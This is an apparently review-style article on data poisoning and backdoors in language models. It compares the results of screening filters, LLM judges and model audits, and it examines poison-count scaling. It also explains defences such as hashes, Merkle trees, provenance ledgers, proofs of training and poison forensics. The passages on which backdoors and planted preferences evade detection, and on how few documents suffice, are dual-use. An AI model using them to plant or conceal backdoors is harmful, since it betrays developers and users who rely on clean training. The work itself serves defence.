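The word filters and judges flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples. On a clean dataset, the ordinary word filter flagged 3.6% of examples and the ordinary judge 7.8%, so they did no better than chance at telling poisoned data from clean data.

The results are weaker evidence against the spectral check and the other outlier methods. Every example in these datasets was poisoned, so there was no unusual minority to find. Draganov and colleagues also took the representations from a separate, ready-made model that turns sentences into vectors, whereas the spectral check relies on a network that has learned the trigger from the suspect data. The tests don't show how the original spectral check would have done on a dataset with, say, 5% poison.

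The judge and the paraphraser don't need a clean majority, so the first objection doesn't apply to them. Draganov and colleagues also tested both defences on a backdoor version of the attack, and the backdoor survived both. Half of the 50,000 examples in that test were clean, and the preference for Catholicism appeared mainly when a prompt mentioned Reagan.

### What did the model audits catch?

Draganov and colleagues then examined the trained models instead of the data. They compared models with a planted preference for Reagan, models with the Reagan-triggered backdoor, and an unpoisoned Gemma 3 model.

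The first audit used Petri, a tool in which one language model questions another at length and a third grades the conversation. The models with the simple preference scored between 6.2 and 7.8 out of ten for "needs attention", and the unpoisoned model scored 6.4. Asking the models directly, for example about their favourite thing or their loyalties, seemed to work much better. A judge found something wrong in every test of the four models with the simple preference and in 30% of tests of the unpoisoned model.

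However, the judge often failed to identify what was wrong. For GPT-4.1 Mini, it identified an attempt to steer the model's opinions in 30% of tests and never mentioned Reagan. For OLMo 2, another of the four models, it identified neither the steering nor Reagan. It may have been reacting partly to something else, such as the very short answers that all these models had learned to give.

On the backdoored models, direct questions raised the alarm in 20% of tests for GPT-4.1, 10% for GPT-4.1 Mini, 80% for Gemma 3 and none for OLMo 2, compared with 10% for the unpoisoned model. The judge never recognised a backdoor from the answers, which is unsurprising because the questions didn't contain the trigger.

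An ordinary knowledge test might have been more revealing. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, GPT-4.1 Mini scored 56% after training on the clean dataset but only 23% to 36% after training on the poisoned ones in the table. The larger GPT-4.1's score fell from 70% to between 50% and 64%. The drop was much smaller with a second group of poisoned datasets, so the test wouldn't be reliable. A defender would also need to know what score to expect after training on clean data.

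### Is it the count or the percentage that matters?

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* found similar results beyond its main experiment. When the researchers resumed Pythia's pretraining with between 0.1% and 5% poisoned data, the success of the language-switching backdoor depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the backdoor passed 80% success at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples in all three cases. In a formula they fitted to these results, the number of poisoned examples needed grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, which is very nearly constant.

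Draganov and colleagues found the opposite. In their tests on Gemma 3, 2,000 poisoned examples had about the same effect as 4,000 when each set made up 40% of the data.

The two findings may be compatible, because the attacks differ in how much clean data works against them. In the two-parameter film-review model, even a million clean reviews that don't mention Bond wouldn't undo a backdoor that depends on the name, because they leave the name's weight unchanged. A rare trigger in a language model is similar, since almost no clean document contains it. A general preference has no trigger and can affect any answer, so every clean example may pull the model back towards its normal behaviour. In a real network, the same parameters serve many purposes, so clean text without the trigger can still affect a backdoor. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened Pythia's backdoor.

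If this explanation is right, the count should matter for backdoors with rare triggers, and the percentage should matter for changes in general behaviour. But the agent experiments only partly match this prediction. The table shows single training runs by Hu and colleagues with the rare-string trigger. The success rates measure how often at least one of 32 attempts succeeded after all post-training.

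| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Poisoned share | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 250 | 0.0003% | 0% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 2,500 | 0.003% | 0.1% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 250 | 0.0001% | 0% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
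| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% |

With 50,000 poisoned documents, the success rates in the three models were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%, so the number of poisoned documents didn't determine success. The poisoned share of the training data didn't determine it either, since the model with the highest success rate had a smaller share than the 0.6-billion-parameter model. Each setting was run only once, so chance could account for much of these differences.

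In these runs 250 documents had no effect, and the same was true for the file-path trigger at all three sizes. This may be partly because the documents were short. They had about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them contained an eighth as much text as the 250 that produced gibberish. But 2,500 of them contained slightly more text than those 250 and still had almost no effect. The behaviour was also more complicated than producing gibberish and had to survive post-training. The figure of 250 documents therefore applies to one simple backdoor, measured straight after pretraining, and other attacks may need many more.

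### How does damage to ordinary text grow with the percentage?

Poison can also make a model worse in general, and a defender might hope to notice this. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, study how this damage depends on the poisoned share ε. They define the damage Δ as the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, compared with an unpoisoned model of the same design. In their experiments it roughly followed a power law,

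Δ ≈ Cε^a

where the exponent a was usually not a whole number. They set out to explain why, since the simplest theory predicts a = 2. In that theory, a small amount of poison moves the parameters by a distance proportional to ε. The clean model is at the lowest point of the loss, where the surface is flat, so the loss rises with the square of the distance. Halder and colleagues prove that a smooth problem of this kind generally gives an exponent of 2, and can never give a fraction.

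Their alternative is a problem in which rare examples carry much of the information. A clean example has a size U, and the chance that U exceeds t is t^−q, so a smaller q means more very large examples. The learner limits the influence of any example with a cap τ. A high cap keeps more of the information in rare clean examples, but it also lets each poison pull harder. Two formulas describe the result, depending on how much data there is for each parameter:

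- Scarce data: Δ = Kτ^−q + Lετ²
- Ample data: Δ is proportional to (Aτ^−(q−1) + Bετ)²

K, L, A and B are constants. In each formula, the first term is the error from capping clean examples and the second is the effect of the poison. With scarce data, most parameters receive no poisoned examples, but those that do have too few clean examples to outweigh them. A share of parameters proportional to ε therefore has an error of size τ, which adds ετ² to the squared error. With ample data, every parameter receives some poisoned examples among many clean ones, which reduces the error to ετ and the squared error to ε²τ².

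The best cap τ makes the two terms about equal. For scarce data, this gives τ ≈ ε^(−1/(q+2)) and an exponent of q/(q + 2). For ample data, it gives τ ≈ ε^(−1/q) and an exponent of 2 − 2/q.

| q | Exponent, scarce data | Exponent, ample data | Fall in damage if poison becomes 100 times rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 10-fold or 100-fold |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.33 | 16-fold or 460-fold |
| 4 | 0.67 | 1.5 | 22-fold or 1,000-fold |

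The smooth theory would predict a 10,000-fold fall. Rare examples therefore make a model more sensitive to small amounts of poison than the theory suggests, especially when data are scarce. Simulations of the simplified problem matched both exponents.

The link to real language models is more speculative. Halder and colleagues suggest that training time acts as the cap, because a model learns some features only after very long training. If so, the exponent should start near 1 early in training, then fall towards 0 in smaller models and rise to between 1 and 2 in larger ones. They acknowledge that this depends on several unproven hypotheses and that the law may not hold for very small shares of poison.

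The theory predicts only how much poisoning harms a model's performance on ordinary text, so it can't show whether a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned examples or their percentage. A backdoor can work even when that harm is too small to measure, as happened with the agents that matched unpoisoned models on benchmarks.

### Where screening helped

Screening works well on poison with recognisable content. Draganov and colleagues tested their word filters and judges on other attacks before concluding that the planted preference was unusually hard to remove. In the table, "informed" means the defence had a description of the attack or a clean reference dataset.

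| Poison | Knowledge | Word filter: recall / false positives | Judge: recall / false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with an odd trigger word | None | 100% / 0% | 100% / 6% |
| Facts that lead a model to adopt Hitler's persona | Informed | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0.07% |
| Questions about Israeli dishes | Informed | 0% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| Answers hidden in choice of wording | Informed | – | 100% / 0% |
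| Answers hidden in names of flowers | Informed | – | 100% / 0% |

In the last two rows, the judge had the code and needed to separate 1,035 coded examples from 1,035 ordinary multiple-choice questions, which is much easier than looking for an unknown attack. The first row is closer to a defender's real situation, and both defences found every poisoned example in it. The judge's false positives in that row were examples without the trigger that it labelled harmful for other reasons, so a developer might want to remove some of them anyway.

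The uninformed judge would work poorly on pretraining data, though. It first reads up to 1,000 random examples and describes any suspicious themes, then looks for those themes in the rest. If 250 of 155 million documents are poisoned, the chance that a sample of 1,000 contains even one is about 0.16%, so the judge would almost always have no poisoned examples to describe. Reading every document would also take a lot of compute. Training on a text takes about three times as much compute as reading it once, so a judge as large as the model itself would add about a third to the compute needed for pretraining. A smaller judge would use less but might miss more poisoned documents. With a 6% false-positive rate, the judge would also discard over nine million documents by mistake.

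An imperfect filter can still stop an attack. In the gibberish experiments, the attack worked with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100, so a filter that caught 60% of the 250 would have stopped it. If a filter had 99% recall, an attacker would need to plant about 25,000 documents for 250 to get through. Hu and colleagues argue that filters need nearly perfect recall, but their results suggest that lower recall would also help. Removing 99% of their roughly 500,000 documents would leave 5,000, and the rare-string attack succeeded on only about 1% of prompts in the 4-billion-parameter runs with 2,500 and 50,000 documents. These estimates hold only if the filter can recognise the kind of poison in use. The best-informed judge found between 1.4% and 5.8% of the poisons that planted a preference, so filtering with it would have made almost no difference to that attack.

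## What does a dataset hash prove?

Rare poison hardly affects the overall statistics of a large dataset, but a cryptographic hash reveals one altered character among 155 million documents as reliably as it reveals a million altered characters. A hash is useful only for comparing the data with an earlier version.

### From bytes to a fingerprint

A hash function is a fixed calculation that turns a file of any practical length into a short string of digits, called its hash or digest. SHA-256, a common choice, always produces 256 bits (32 bytes), usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. The same bytes always give the same hash, and the calculation uses no secret, so anyone can repeat it. A small change to the input gives an unrelated result:

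| Input | First 16 digits of the SHA-256 hash |
|---|---|
| hello | 2cf24dba5fb0a30e |
| Hello | 185f8db32271fe25 |

These two inputs differ by a single bit.

NIST, the US standards institute, calls SHA-256 secure because it is computationally infeasible to find an input that produces a given hash, or two different inputs with the same hash. Such pairs must exist because there are far more possible files than hashes, but nobody knows a practical way to find one. An attacker would need about 2²⁵⁶ attempts to produce a poisoned file with the same hash as an existing clean file.

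A dishonest supplier has an easier task because it can prepare both files, one to show an inspector and one to deliver later. Any two files with the same hash will do. Finding such a pair takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or roughly ten trillion years at a billion billion attempts per second. Researchers have found matching pairs for the older functions MD5 and SHA-1, so neither is safe when the supplier might be dishonest.

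### What a match leaves open

If a dataset's hash matches a reference hash, its bytes are, for all practical purposes, the same as those hashed earlier. *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (Dang, 2012) describes the purpose of digests in the same limited terms, as detecting whether messages have changed since their digests were generated.

A matching hash doesn't show that the data are true or free of poison. A picture of a plane labelled "bird" can still match its hash. A match also doesn't show where the data came from, because anyone can hash any file, or that anyone trained a model on them, because a developer could publish the hash of one dataset and use another. *Training Witnesses*, a 2026 design, tries to address this last problem by tying data hashes to individual training steps. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) claims that a dataset hash binds the trainer to "the exact dataset used",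 but acknowledges that its records don't prove that the training computation was correct.

Anyone with write access can still change a hashed file, so "immutable hash" is loose wording. The change is detectable only if the reference hash is stored where the attacker can't alter it. For example, the download page for *Dataset fingerprinting library*, a tool from the security company Trail of Bits, lists a SHA-256 hash for each file in version 0.0.1. An attacker who replaced both a file and its listed hash would fool a user who compared the two, but a user who had saved the original hash beforehand would notice the change.

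Ali and Cassioli (2026), in *Structure-Aware Merkle Trees for Tamper-Localizable Dataset and Model Integrity*, raise the same problem on a larger scale, because the administrator of a central registry of hashes can silently rewrite it. They therefore store their reference hashes on a public blockchain. Even there, an entry proves only that some account registered a hash at a certain time, so a user still needs another trusted source to identify the data owner's account.

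### Checking one shard with a Merkle tree

If a whole dataset has a single hash, a machine that needs only one shard has to read every shard to check the one it needs. A Merkle tree avoids this. Suppose there are eight shards, and let H be the hash function and ‖ mean joining two strings end to end.

1. Hash each shard to get h₁ to h₈.
2. Join the hashes in pairs and hash each pair, so that h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂), and likewise for h₃₄, h₅₆ and h₇₈.
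3. Do the same again to get h₁₂₃₄ and h₅₆₇₈.
4. Hash those two together to get the Merkle root, a single hash that depends on every byte of all eight shards.

A machine that has the correct root and receives shard 3 needs only three more hashes to check it. These are the "siblings", the other hash in each pair on the path from shard 3 to the root.

| Calculation | Sibling supplied |
|---|---|
| h₃ = H(shard 3) | none |
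| h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄) | h₄ |
| h₁₂₃₄ = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄) | h₁₂ |
| root = H(h₁₂₃₄ ‖ h₅₆₇₈) | h₅₆₇₈ |

If the last result equals the correct root, shard 3 is unchanged. The siblings can come from an untrusted source, even the attacker. To make an altered shard pass, the attacker would have to find false siblings that still lead to the correct root, and that would require two different inputs with the same hash.

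Doubling the number of shards adds only one sibling hash. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, a million shards need about 20 sibling hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. A list of all million shard hashes would take 32 megabytes.

Ali and Cassioli put the label "leaf:" before data and "node:" before joined hashes in the tree, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as a piece of data. If a level has an odd number of hashes, they pair the last one with itself. On its own, this would give three shards the same root as four shards whose last two are identical, and an attacker could duplicate a shard unnoticed. Including each item's position in its hash prevents this, because the copy would have a different position and therefore a different hash. *OVIG* (2026), a design for checking training runs, does this.

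A valid check on each shard also doesn't show that every shard has arrived, so the machine needs the expected number of shards.

### Choosing what to hash

Hashing whole files is simple, but a mismatch doesn't show whether someone has flipped one label or replaced everything. Hashing each record separately shows which records changed. Ali and Cassioli hash every cell of a table together with its column name and row number. After a mismatch, they compare the hash tree with one built from an authentic copy to identify the altered cells. This matters most when a model has already trained on the altered data, because two flipped labels may require only minor retraining, while thousands would require a full investigation.

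The prototype located every change in its tests, as expected when each cell has its own hash, but it was much slower than hashing by row. A table with 50 rows and 30 columns took 195 milliseconds to hash cell by cell, compared with 7 milliseconds row by row. At the slower rate, a hundred million cells would take about three and a half hours. For text, hashing whole documents is a less demanding compromise. The hashes of 155 million documents would take up about 5 gigabytes, far less than the text itself.

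A record's hash can also cover information about the record. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) includes each example's label, source, licence and preprocessing in the hash. Changing any of these later would alter the hash, but the recorded source could have been wrong from the start.

Harmless changes cause mismatches too. Sorting the records differently, recompressing a file or saving it with different line endings all change the bytes. To avoid this, people usually convert the data to a canonical form, an agreed way of writing them as bytes, before hashing. But the hash then doesn't cover anything the conversion discards. If the conversion puts all text into lower case, someone could change the capitals in the original without changing the hash. The training program should therefore read the converted data, not the original. Similarly, if the record hashes are sorted before being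 combined, the result doesn't depend on the order of the records, but that order can affect what a model learns.

Developers usually keep these details in a manifest, a file that lists each shard's name, size and hash, along with the versions of the dataset and the cleaning code. The manifest has its own hash. A training run that specifies this hash rather than "the latest version" either gets exactly the listed data or stops. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* applies a similar idea to datasets, using a specification originally designed to reveal tampering with media files.

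Continually updated data are harder to verify with a hash. A developer can hash a daily snapshot, or each batch as it arrives, and record which ones a model trained on. That record helps later investigations, but a new batch has no earlier version to match, so its hash can't show whether its contents are acceptable. The library from Trail of Bits can fingerprint streamed data, but its example computes the fingerprint only after the stream has ended, when the recipient may already have used the data.

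### Similarity fingerprints

An exact hash can't distinguish a dataset with one new record from a completely different dataset. Trail of Bits' *Datasig*, a prototype released in May 2025, estimates how much two datasets overlap. It hashes every record and applies MinHash to the resulting set of numbers.

MinHash scrambles the numbers that represent a dataset's records in a fixed way and keeps only the smallest result. It repeats this with many different scramblings, and the list of smallest results is the dataset's fingerprint. If two datasets share a fraction J of all the distinct records found in either, each scrambling has a probability J of giving both the same smallest result. This is because each of those distinct records is equally likely to give the smallest result overall, and the two datasets' results match only if that record is in both. The share of matching entries in the two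 fingerprints therefore estimates J.

Datasig keeps 400 entries, for which Trail of Bits give an error margin of about 5%. The standard error of such an estimate is √(J(1 − J)/400), at most 2.5 percentage points, so a 5-point margin should hold about 95% of the time. Halving it would take four times as many entries. The published tests used the MNIST handwritten digits:

| Datasets compared | True overlap | Estimated overlap |
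|---|---|---|
| Training set with itself | 100% | 100% |
| Training set with half of it | 50% | 52.5% |
| Training set with test set | 0% | 0% |
| Both sets combined with test set | 14.28% | 13% |

The fingerprint stays the same if someone reorders the records or divides them into different shards, and it changes only gradually as records are added or removed. But Datasig hashes each record exactly, so a resized photograph counts as a new record.

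This tolerance makes the fingerprint a poor way to detect poison. Suppose an attacker adds 250 documents to 100 million. The old and new datasets overlap by 99.99975%, and the probability that all 400 entries still match is that figure to the power of 400, or 99.9%. The fingerprint would almost certainly stay the same, even though an exact hash would change.

Trail of Bits also suggests using fingerprints to check whether a model might have trained on compromised data. That could work if the compromised dataset and the training set are similar in size. But if a developer mixed 10,000 compromised documents into 100 million others, the overlap would be about 0.01%, and there would be a 96% chance that none of the fingerprint's 400 entries matched. Datasig also computes an exact identifier for each dataset, so a defender can use the identifier to detect changes and the fingerprint to look for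 related datasets.

### Poisoned Acoustics: a measured attack and a proposed defence

*Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) combines hashes, a Merkle tree and signatures into one design for protecting training data. The paper also measures an attack but doesn't test the defence against it.

The attack targeted a network that identifies vehicles from recordings of traffic in Melbourne. Of about 9,600 clips, 84% were of cars and fewer than 3% were of trucks. Dahme relabelled 48 truck clips as cars, which was 0.5% of the dataset but about a quarter of the trucks used for training. Over three training runs, the networks classified an average of 95.7% of the test trucks as cars, while overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Dahme points out that misclassifying every example of a rare class lowers overall accuracy by at most that class's share of the data.

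Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. If the clean network had recognised nearly all the trucks, misclassifying 95.7% of them should have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 percentage points. Either the clean network already got most of them wrong, or accuracy on other classes happened to rise enough to offset the loss. Always answering "car" would have scored 84%, so the clean network may not have been good at recognising trucks. The paper also reports a test with 192 relabelled truck clips, although only about 182 were available for training.

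In the proposed defence, each clip's entry in the Merkle tree is

SHA-256(identifier ‖ label ‖ hash of the recording ‖ hash of its features)

where the features are the processed version of the sound that the network reads. Relabelling a single clip afterwards would change the root. Before loading any data, the training program recalculates the root and stops if it doesn't match. Each stage of preparation also signs its output. A digital signature requires a secret key, but anyone with the matching public key can check it, so an attacker who replaced both the data and the root would still need the secret key to sign them.

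Dahme wrote code for the Merkle check but reports no measurements of its speed, false alarms or performance against an attacker. The design would detect labels changed after the tree was built, but not labels an annotation supplier had changed beforehand, although the paper's threat model includes such a supplier. Dahme concludes that cryptographic measures are the only reliable defences against the attacks. Yet Dahme also says, when comparing controls, that checking accuracy for each class would reveal the relabelling.

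The signatures use ML-DSA-65, a post-quantum scheme (one designed to resist quantum computers). Dahme chose it because a future quantum computer could forge common elliptic-curve signatures, and a dataset's records may have to remain trustworthy for ten years or more. In December 2026, after AI companies had reported weaknesses in widely used cryptography, the NSA advised an immediate move to post-quantum schemes. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers that common 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. Anthropic and OpenAI did not name the affected algorithms in their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), but they said the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which include ML-DSA.

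Dahme notes that SHA-256 should keep 128-bit security even against a quantum computer, because the best general quantum search would still need about 2¹²⁸ steps to find an input with a given hash. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, Aumasson (2026) expects language models not to break symmetric cryptography, which includes hash functions, but the evidence comes mainly from the AES cipher, not from SHA-256.

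ML-DSA relies on problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, and in November 2026 researchers announced a new quantum attack on problems of this kind. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that, against the current standards, the attack needs vastly more computation than earlier ones, which were already far from practical. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, likewise sees no need for immediate action. CIRG recommend choosing the highest security level that an application can support and making schemes easy to replace. ML-DSA-65 is the middle of three levels, so a pipeline that can handle larger signatures would do better with ML-DSA-87.

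## What does a provenance ledger add to a hash?

A provenance ledger records who made each version of a dataset and what they made it from, which a hash does not. The ledger is append-only and usually signed. Developers add an entry whenever they obtain data, change it or train a model on it.

### One ledger entry

This invented entry, with shortened hashes, records a cleaning step.

| Field | Example |
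|---|---|
| Input hashes | 9c41… and 07be… (two shards of film reviews) |
| Source | Supplier B, delivery of 3 March 2026 |
| Transformation | Removed duplicates and reviews under 20 words |
| Code version | 51fa… (hash of the cleaning program and its settings) |
| Output hash | e5d2… (one cleaned shard) |
| Time | 4 March 2026, 14:05 |
| Signer | The data team, with its signature on all the fields above |

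An auditor can check part of this by rerunning the recorded program on the two input shards. If the program always gives the same output for the same input, the resulting file should have the recorded output hash. Rerunning the program can't confirm the source or the time, so the auditor has to trust the signer for those or find a separate signature from supplier B.

The cleaned shard's hash then appears as an input hash in later entries, such as the one for a training run, so an auditor can trace a model back to the original deliveries. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, Microsoft, 2021) describes VAMP, a prototype that keeps similar records, called manifests, for datasets, training software and models.

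### Signatures, append-only logs and witnesses

A signature reveals any change made by someone without the secret key, but the key holder could replace an entry with a backdated one and sign it.

An append-only log makes this harder. Each entry also contains the hash of the entry before it. Suppose a user has saved the hash of entry 100 and the log's operator then alters entry 40. The hash of entry 40 changes, which changes entry 41, and so on up to entry 100, which no longer matches the saved hash. The log also fixes the order of entries. Stokes and colleagues point out that a signature gives weaker evidence of timing unless a trusted timestamp authority supplies the time, because the signer may have set their clock wrong on purpose.

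The operator could still keep two logs and show one to auditors and the other to customers. Independent witnesses can prevent this by checking that the latest log extends the one they saw before, then signing its newest hash. Users who require signatures from several witnesses will reject a second log that lacks them.

| Measure | What it reveals | Whom the user must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Changes by anyone without the key | The signer, and the authority that links the key to a name |
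| Append-only log | Changes to old entries, if someone saved a later hash | The operator, not to show people different logs |
| Independent witnesses | A rewritten log or a second version | Enough of the witnesses, not to collude |

None of these measures makes a false entry true.

A blockchain is a log that many computers maintain together under rules for agreeing on the next entry. It offers more than a signed log when the participants can't agree on an operator or a set of witnesses, as might happen among competing suppliers. It can also prevent one operator from refusing to record an entry. But if one company runs all the computers, it can rewrite the chain as easily as an ordinary log. If the participants already trust several independent witnesses, a signed log gives them much the same protection more simply. A company that wants public evidence of its own log's state can periodically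 post only the latest hash to a public blockchain.

VAMP uses a ledger built with Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework. The framework runs in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a computer designed to protect programs even from the computer's operator. The ledger issues a receipt for each entry, so a user can later confirm that the entry exists without querying the ledger.

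### What Microsoft's prototype checks

Stokes and colleagues adapted VAMP from AMP, an earlier system for authenticating photographs, video and audio. It works as follows.

1. The dataset's creator hashes the data and labels, puts the hashes in a manifest with a description of the dataset, and signs the manifest. Software suppliers do the same for the training code.
2. The creator embeds the manifest in the file or stores it separately. If the creator uploads it to the VAMP service, the service writes the manifest or its hash to the ledger.
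3. Before training, the model's developer checks every signature, recalculates the hashes of the data, labels and software, and continues only if they match. If the data arrive as a stream, these checks can continue during training.
4. The developer signs a manifest for the finished model, with links to the manifests of everything that went into it. Users can then check the model before they run it.

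Some developers want to recheck each minibatch, the small group of examples that a model processes at once. The best minibatch size is often unknown in advance, so VAMP needs a set of hashes for every size the developer might choose. For a million examples and sizes of 32, 64, 128 and 256, that is only about 59,000 hashes, or less than 2 megabytes. Stokes and colleagues don't measure the overhead of protecting machine-learning data, and they refer to tests of AMP for the ledger's speed.

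VAMP should reveal changes made to a dataset in storage or in transit after its creator has signed it. It also covers tampering with the training software or the finished model. Stokes and colleagues wrote that training data usually had weak protection, rarely more than an MD5 hash on a website.

These protections rest on strong assumptions. In the preprint, Stokes and colleagues assume that the VAMP service, the manifest database, the ledger, the certificate authorities and every computer's operating system are secure. They also name insiders as a threat, but an insider who controls the training computer could skip the check. Their conclusion describes VAMP as mitigating "one class of data poisoning attacks", which is a narrower claim than the preprint's title makes.

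### Did the model train on the recorded data?

The model's manifest is still the developer's own account of the training run, and it could name a dataset the developer never used. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) propose ways for an outside verifier to test such an account. They call any protocol that does this a proof-of-training-data.

The developer gives the verifier the data, the training code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original, so Choi and colleagues combine three methods that need less.

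First, the data determine the random choices in training. The developer calculates a seed

s = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₐ) ‖ r)

where d₁ to dₐ are the training examples, H is a hash function and r is a short number that the developer can vary to make several runs. The seed fixes the model's starting parameters and the order of the examples. Without this rule, a cheat could take a finished model and work backwards to a starting point or a set of fake examples that appear to lead to it. With the rule, changing even one bit of the fake data changes both the starting point and the order, so the cheat has to begin again.

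Second, the verifier looks for signs that the model has recently seen the examples. For an example d and a checkpoint W, the memorization score is

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out examples − loss on d

If the average loss on held-out examples is 3.20 and the loss on d is 3.05, the score is 0.15. Choi and colleagues found that a data segment's average score usually peaks at the first checkpoint after the model trains on it, then fades. If the developer lists a segment as trained on between checkpoints 6 and 7, but its average score doesn't rise at checkpoint 7, something is wrong.

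Third, the verifier retrains a few suspicious segments and compares the results with the developer's checkpoints. The two never match exactly, because of small differences in how hardware does the calculations, so the verifier has to allow some tolerance.

The main tests used GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, trained on 8.8 billion tokens in 18 segments. Choi and colleagues also found the memorization pattern in Pythia models with up to one billion parameters, and it was clearer in the larger ones. They simulated four kinds of false account.

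| False account | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Checkpoints from two different runs joined together | A large jump in the parameters, and no memory of earlier segments |
| Invented checkpoints between two real ones | No rise in memorization where there should be one |
| Reported data left out of training | Too many examples with little or no rise in memorization |
| Unreported data added to one segment | An unusually large change in the parameters, then a mismatch on retraining |

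When run on 1% of the examples, the seed and memorization tests add about 1.3% to the computation of the original run. Each segment of the GPT-2 run was about 5.6% of the total, so retraining three would add another 17%. If the developer had hidden data in nine of the 18 segments, three segments chosen at random would include at least one of the nine about 90% of the time. If all the hidden data were in one segment, they would include it about 17% of the time.

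Unreported data is the hardest case because the verifier can't test whether the model memorized examples the verifier has never seen. It also matters most for poisoning. The smaller addition in the tests was computer code equal to 5% of a segment, or about 25 million tokens, whereas the 250 documents that backdoored language models in the experiments described earlier contained about 420,000 tokens. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect small additions or the backdoors they might insert. The method also requires access to the developer's confidential data and model, and it doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where the data don't exist before training begins.

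### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof of training could close this gap. It lets the developer prove to a verifier that a training calculation was correct without revealing anything else about the data or the parameters. Most designs have four parts.

1. The developer publishes commitments to the data and parameters. A commitment works like a hash that also hides what it covers.
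2. The developer rewrites the training step as arithmetic on whole numbers. This includes the model's output, the gradients and the change to the parameters.
3. For each matrix multiplication, a method called sumcheck reduces a claim about the whole table of results to a claim about one random point. A wrong table has only a negligible chance of passing.
4. For functions that are awkward to express as simple arithmetic, the developer proves that every pair of input and output appears in a public table of correct answers.

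An extra document anywhere in a proved training run would make the calculation inconsistent with the committed data, however small its effect on the model. But according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), training is much harder to prove than a single answer from a finished model, because it is long and often random, and each step depends on the last.

In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved fine-tuning steps for language models with up to 13 billion parameters, using LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), by Liang, Guo and colleagues, gives figures for Kaizen, an older system that proves full training steps on a small image network. The table also shows Liang, Guo and colleagues' own system.

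| System | Model | What one proof covers | Time for commitments | Time to prove | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | 10 million parameters | One full training step | 218 s | 882 s | 0.13 s |
| zkLoRA | OPT, 13 billion | One fine-tuning step on one example | 554 s | 249 s | 3.7 s |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | The model's score on 512 tokens | about 1,600–1,850 s | 131 s | under 0.5 s |

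At zkLoRA's speed, proving one fine-tuning example takes more than 13 minutes, so one pass through 10,000 examples would take about 93 days on one A100 processor. A developer could divide the work among many processors after the run, but the commitments, at 233 megabytes per step, would still take up 2.3 terabytes. Proving a whole pretraining run on billions of tokens is far from practical with these time and storage requirements.

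zkLLMPoT proves how well a model predicts test text that an auditor chooses after the developer has committed to the finished model. Despite its name, it doesn't prove which data the model trained on. Its timings are sums of measurements of separate components on artificial inputs, with some measurements estimated from smaller or larger cases. Liang and colleagues compare their system with Kaizen and other earlier methods but not with zkLoRA, which had already reached the same model size for a more relevant task.

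Another design, ZkAudit, might also make a proof useful for finding poison. According to the survey, the developer first commits to the dataset and the model and proves that one produced the other. Auditors can later ask for the result of a calculation they choose, which in principle could be an outlier check on data they never see. Liang and colleagues list ZkAudit as taking 328 seconds per training step on an image network with 3.5 million parameters.

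### Tracing poison after an attack

A ledger can be more useful after an attack than before it. Suppose someone finds poison in a shard from supplier B. The ledger records that the shard was cleaned and added to dataset D, that model M₁ was trained on D, and that another team later fine-tuned M₁ on entirely different data to make M₂. A search of M₂'s fine-tuning data would find nothing from supplier B, but the developer can trace the shard forward through the ledger to both models. The developer can also list everything else that came from supplier B and inspect or withdraw it. Deleting the data doesn't repair a model that has learned from it, so the developer may still have to retrain both models.

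This search needs a starting point, and in *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) use one successful attack. They take an input that the model misclassified and look for the training examples responsible.

1. For each training example, calculate how the last layer's parameters would change if the model were pushed to give every class the same probability for that example. This approximates the effect of forgetting the example.
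2. Use k-means to divide the examples into two clusters with different effects.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the model to forget one cluster while keeping its answers on the rest of the data.
4. Give the copy the attack input. If the copy is at least as confident in the attacker's answer as before, the forgotten cluster wasn't needed for the attack, so remove it from suspicion.
5. Repeat with the remaining examples until no more clusters can be ruled out.

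Suppose the original model's loss on the attacker's answer is 0.1. If removing cluster A's influence from the model lowers that loss to 0.08, cluster A is clean. If removing cluster B's influence instead raises it to 2.5, cluster B contains poison.

Shan and colleagues tested six attacks in nine combinations of attack and dataset, with 1,000 successful attack inputs for each. The table shows six of the nine.

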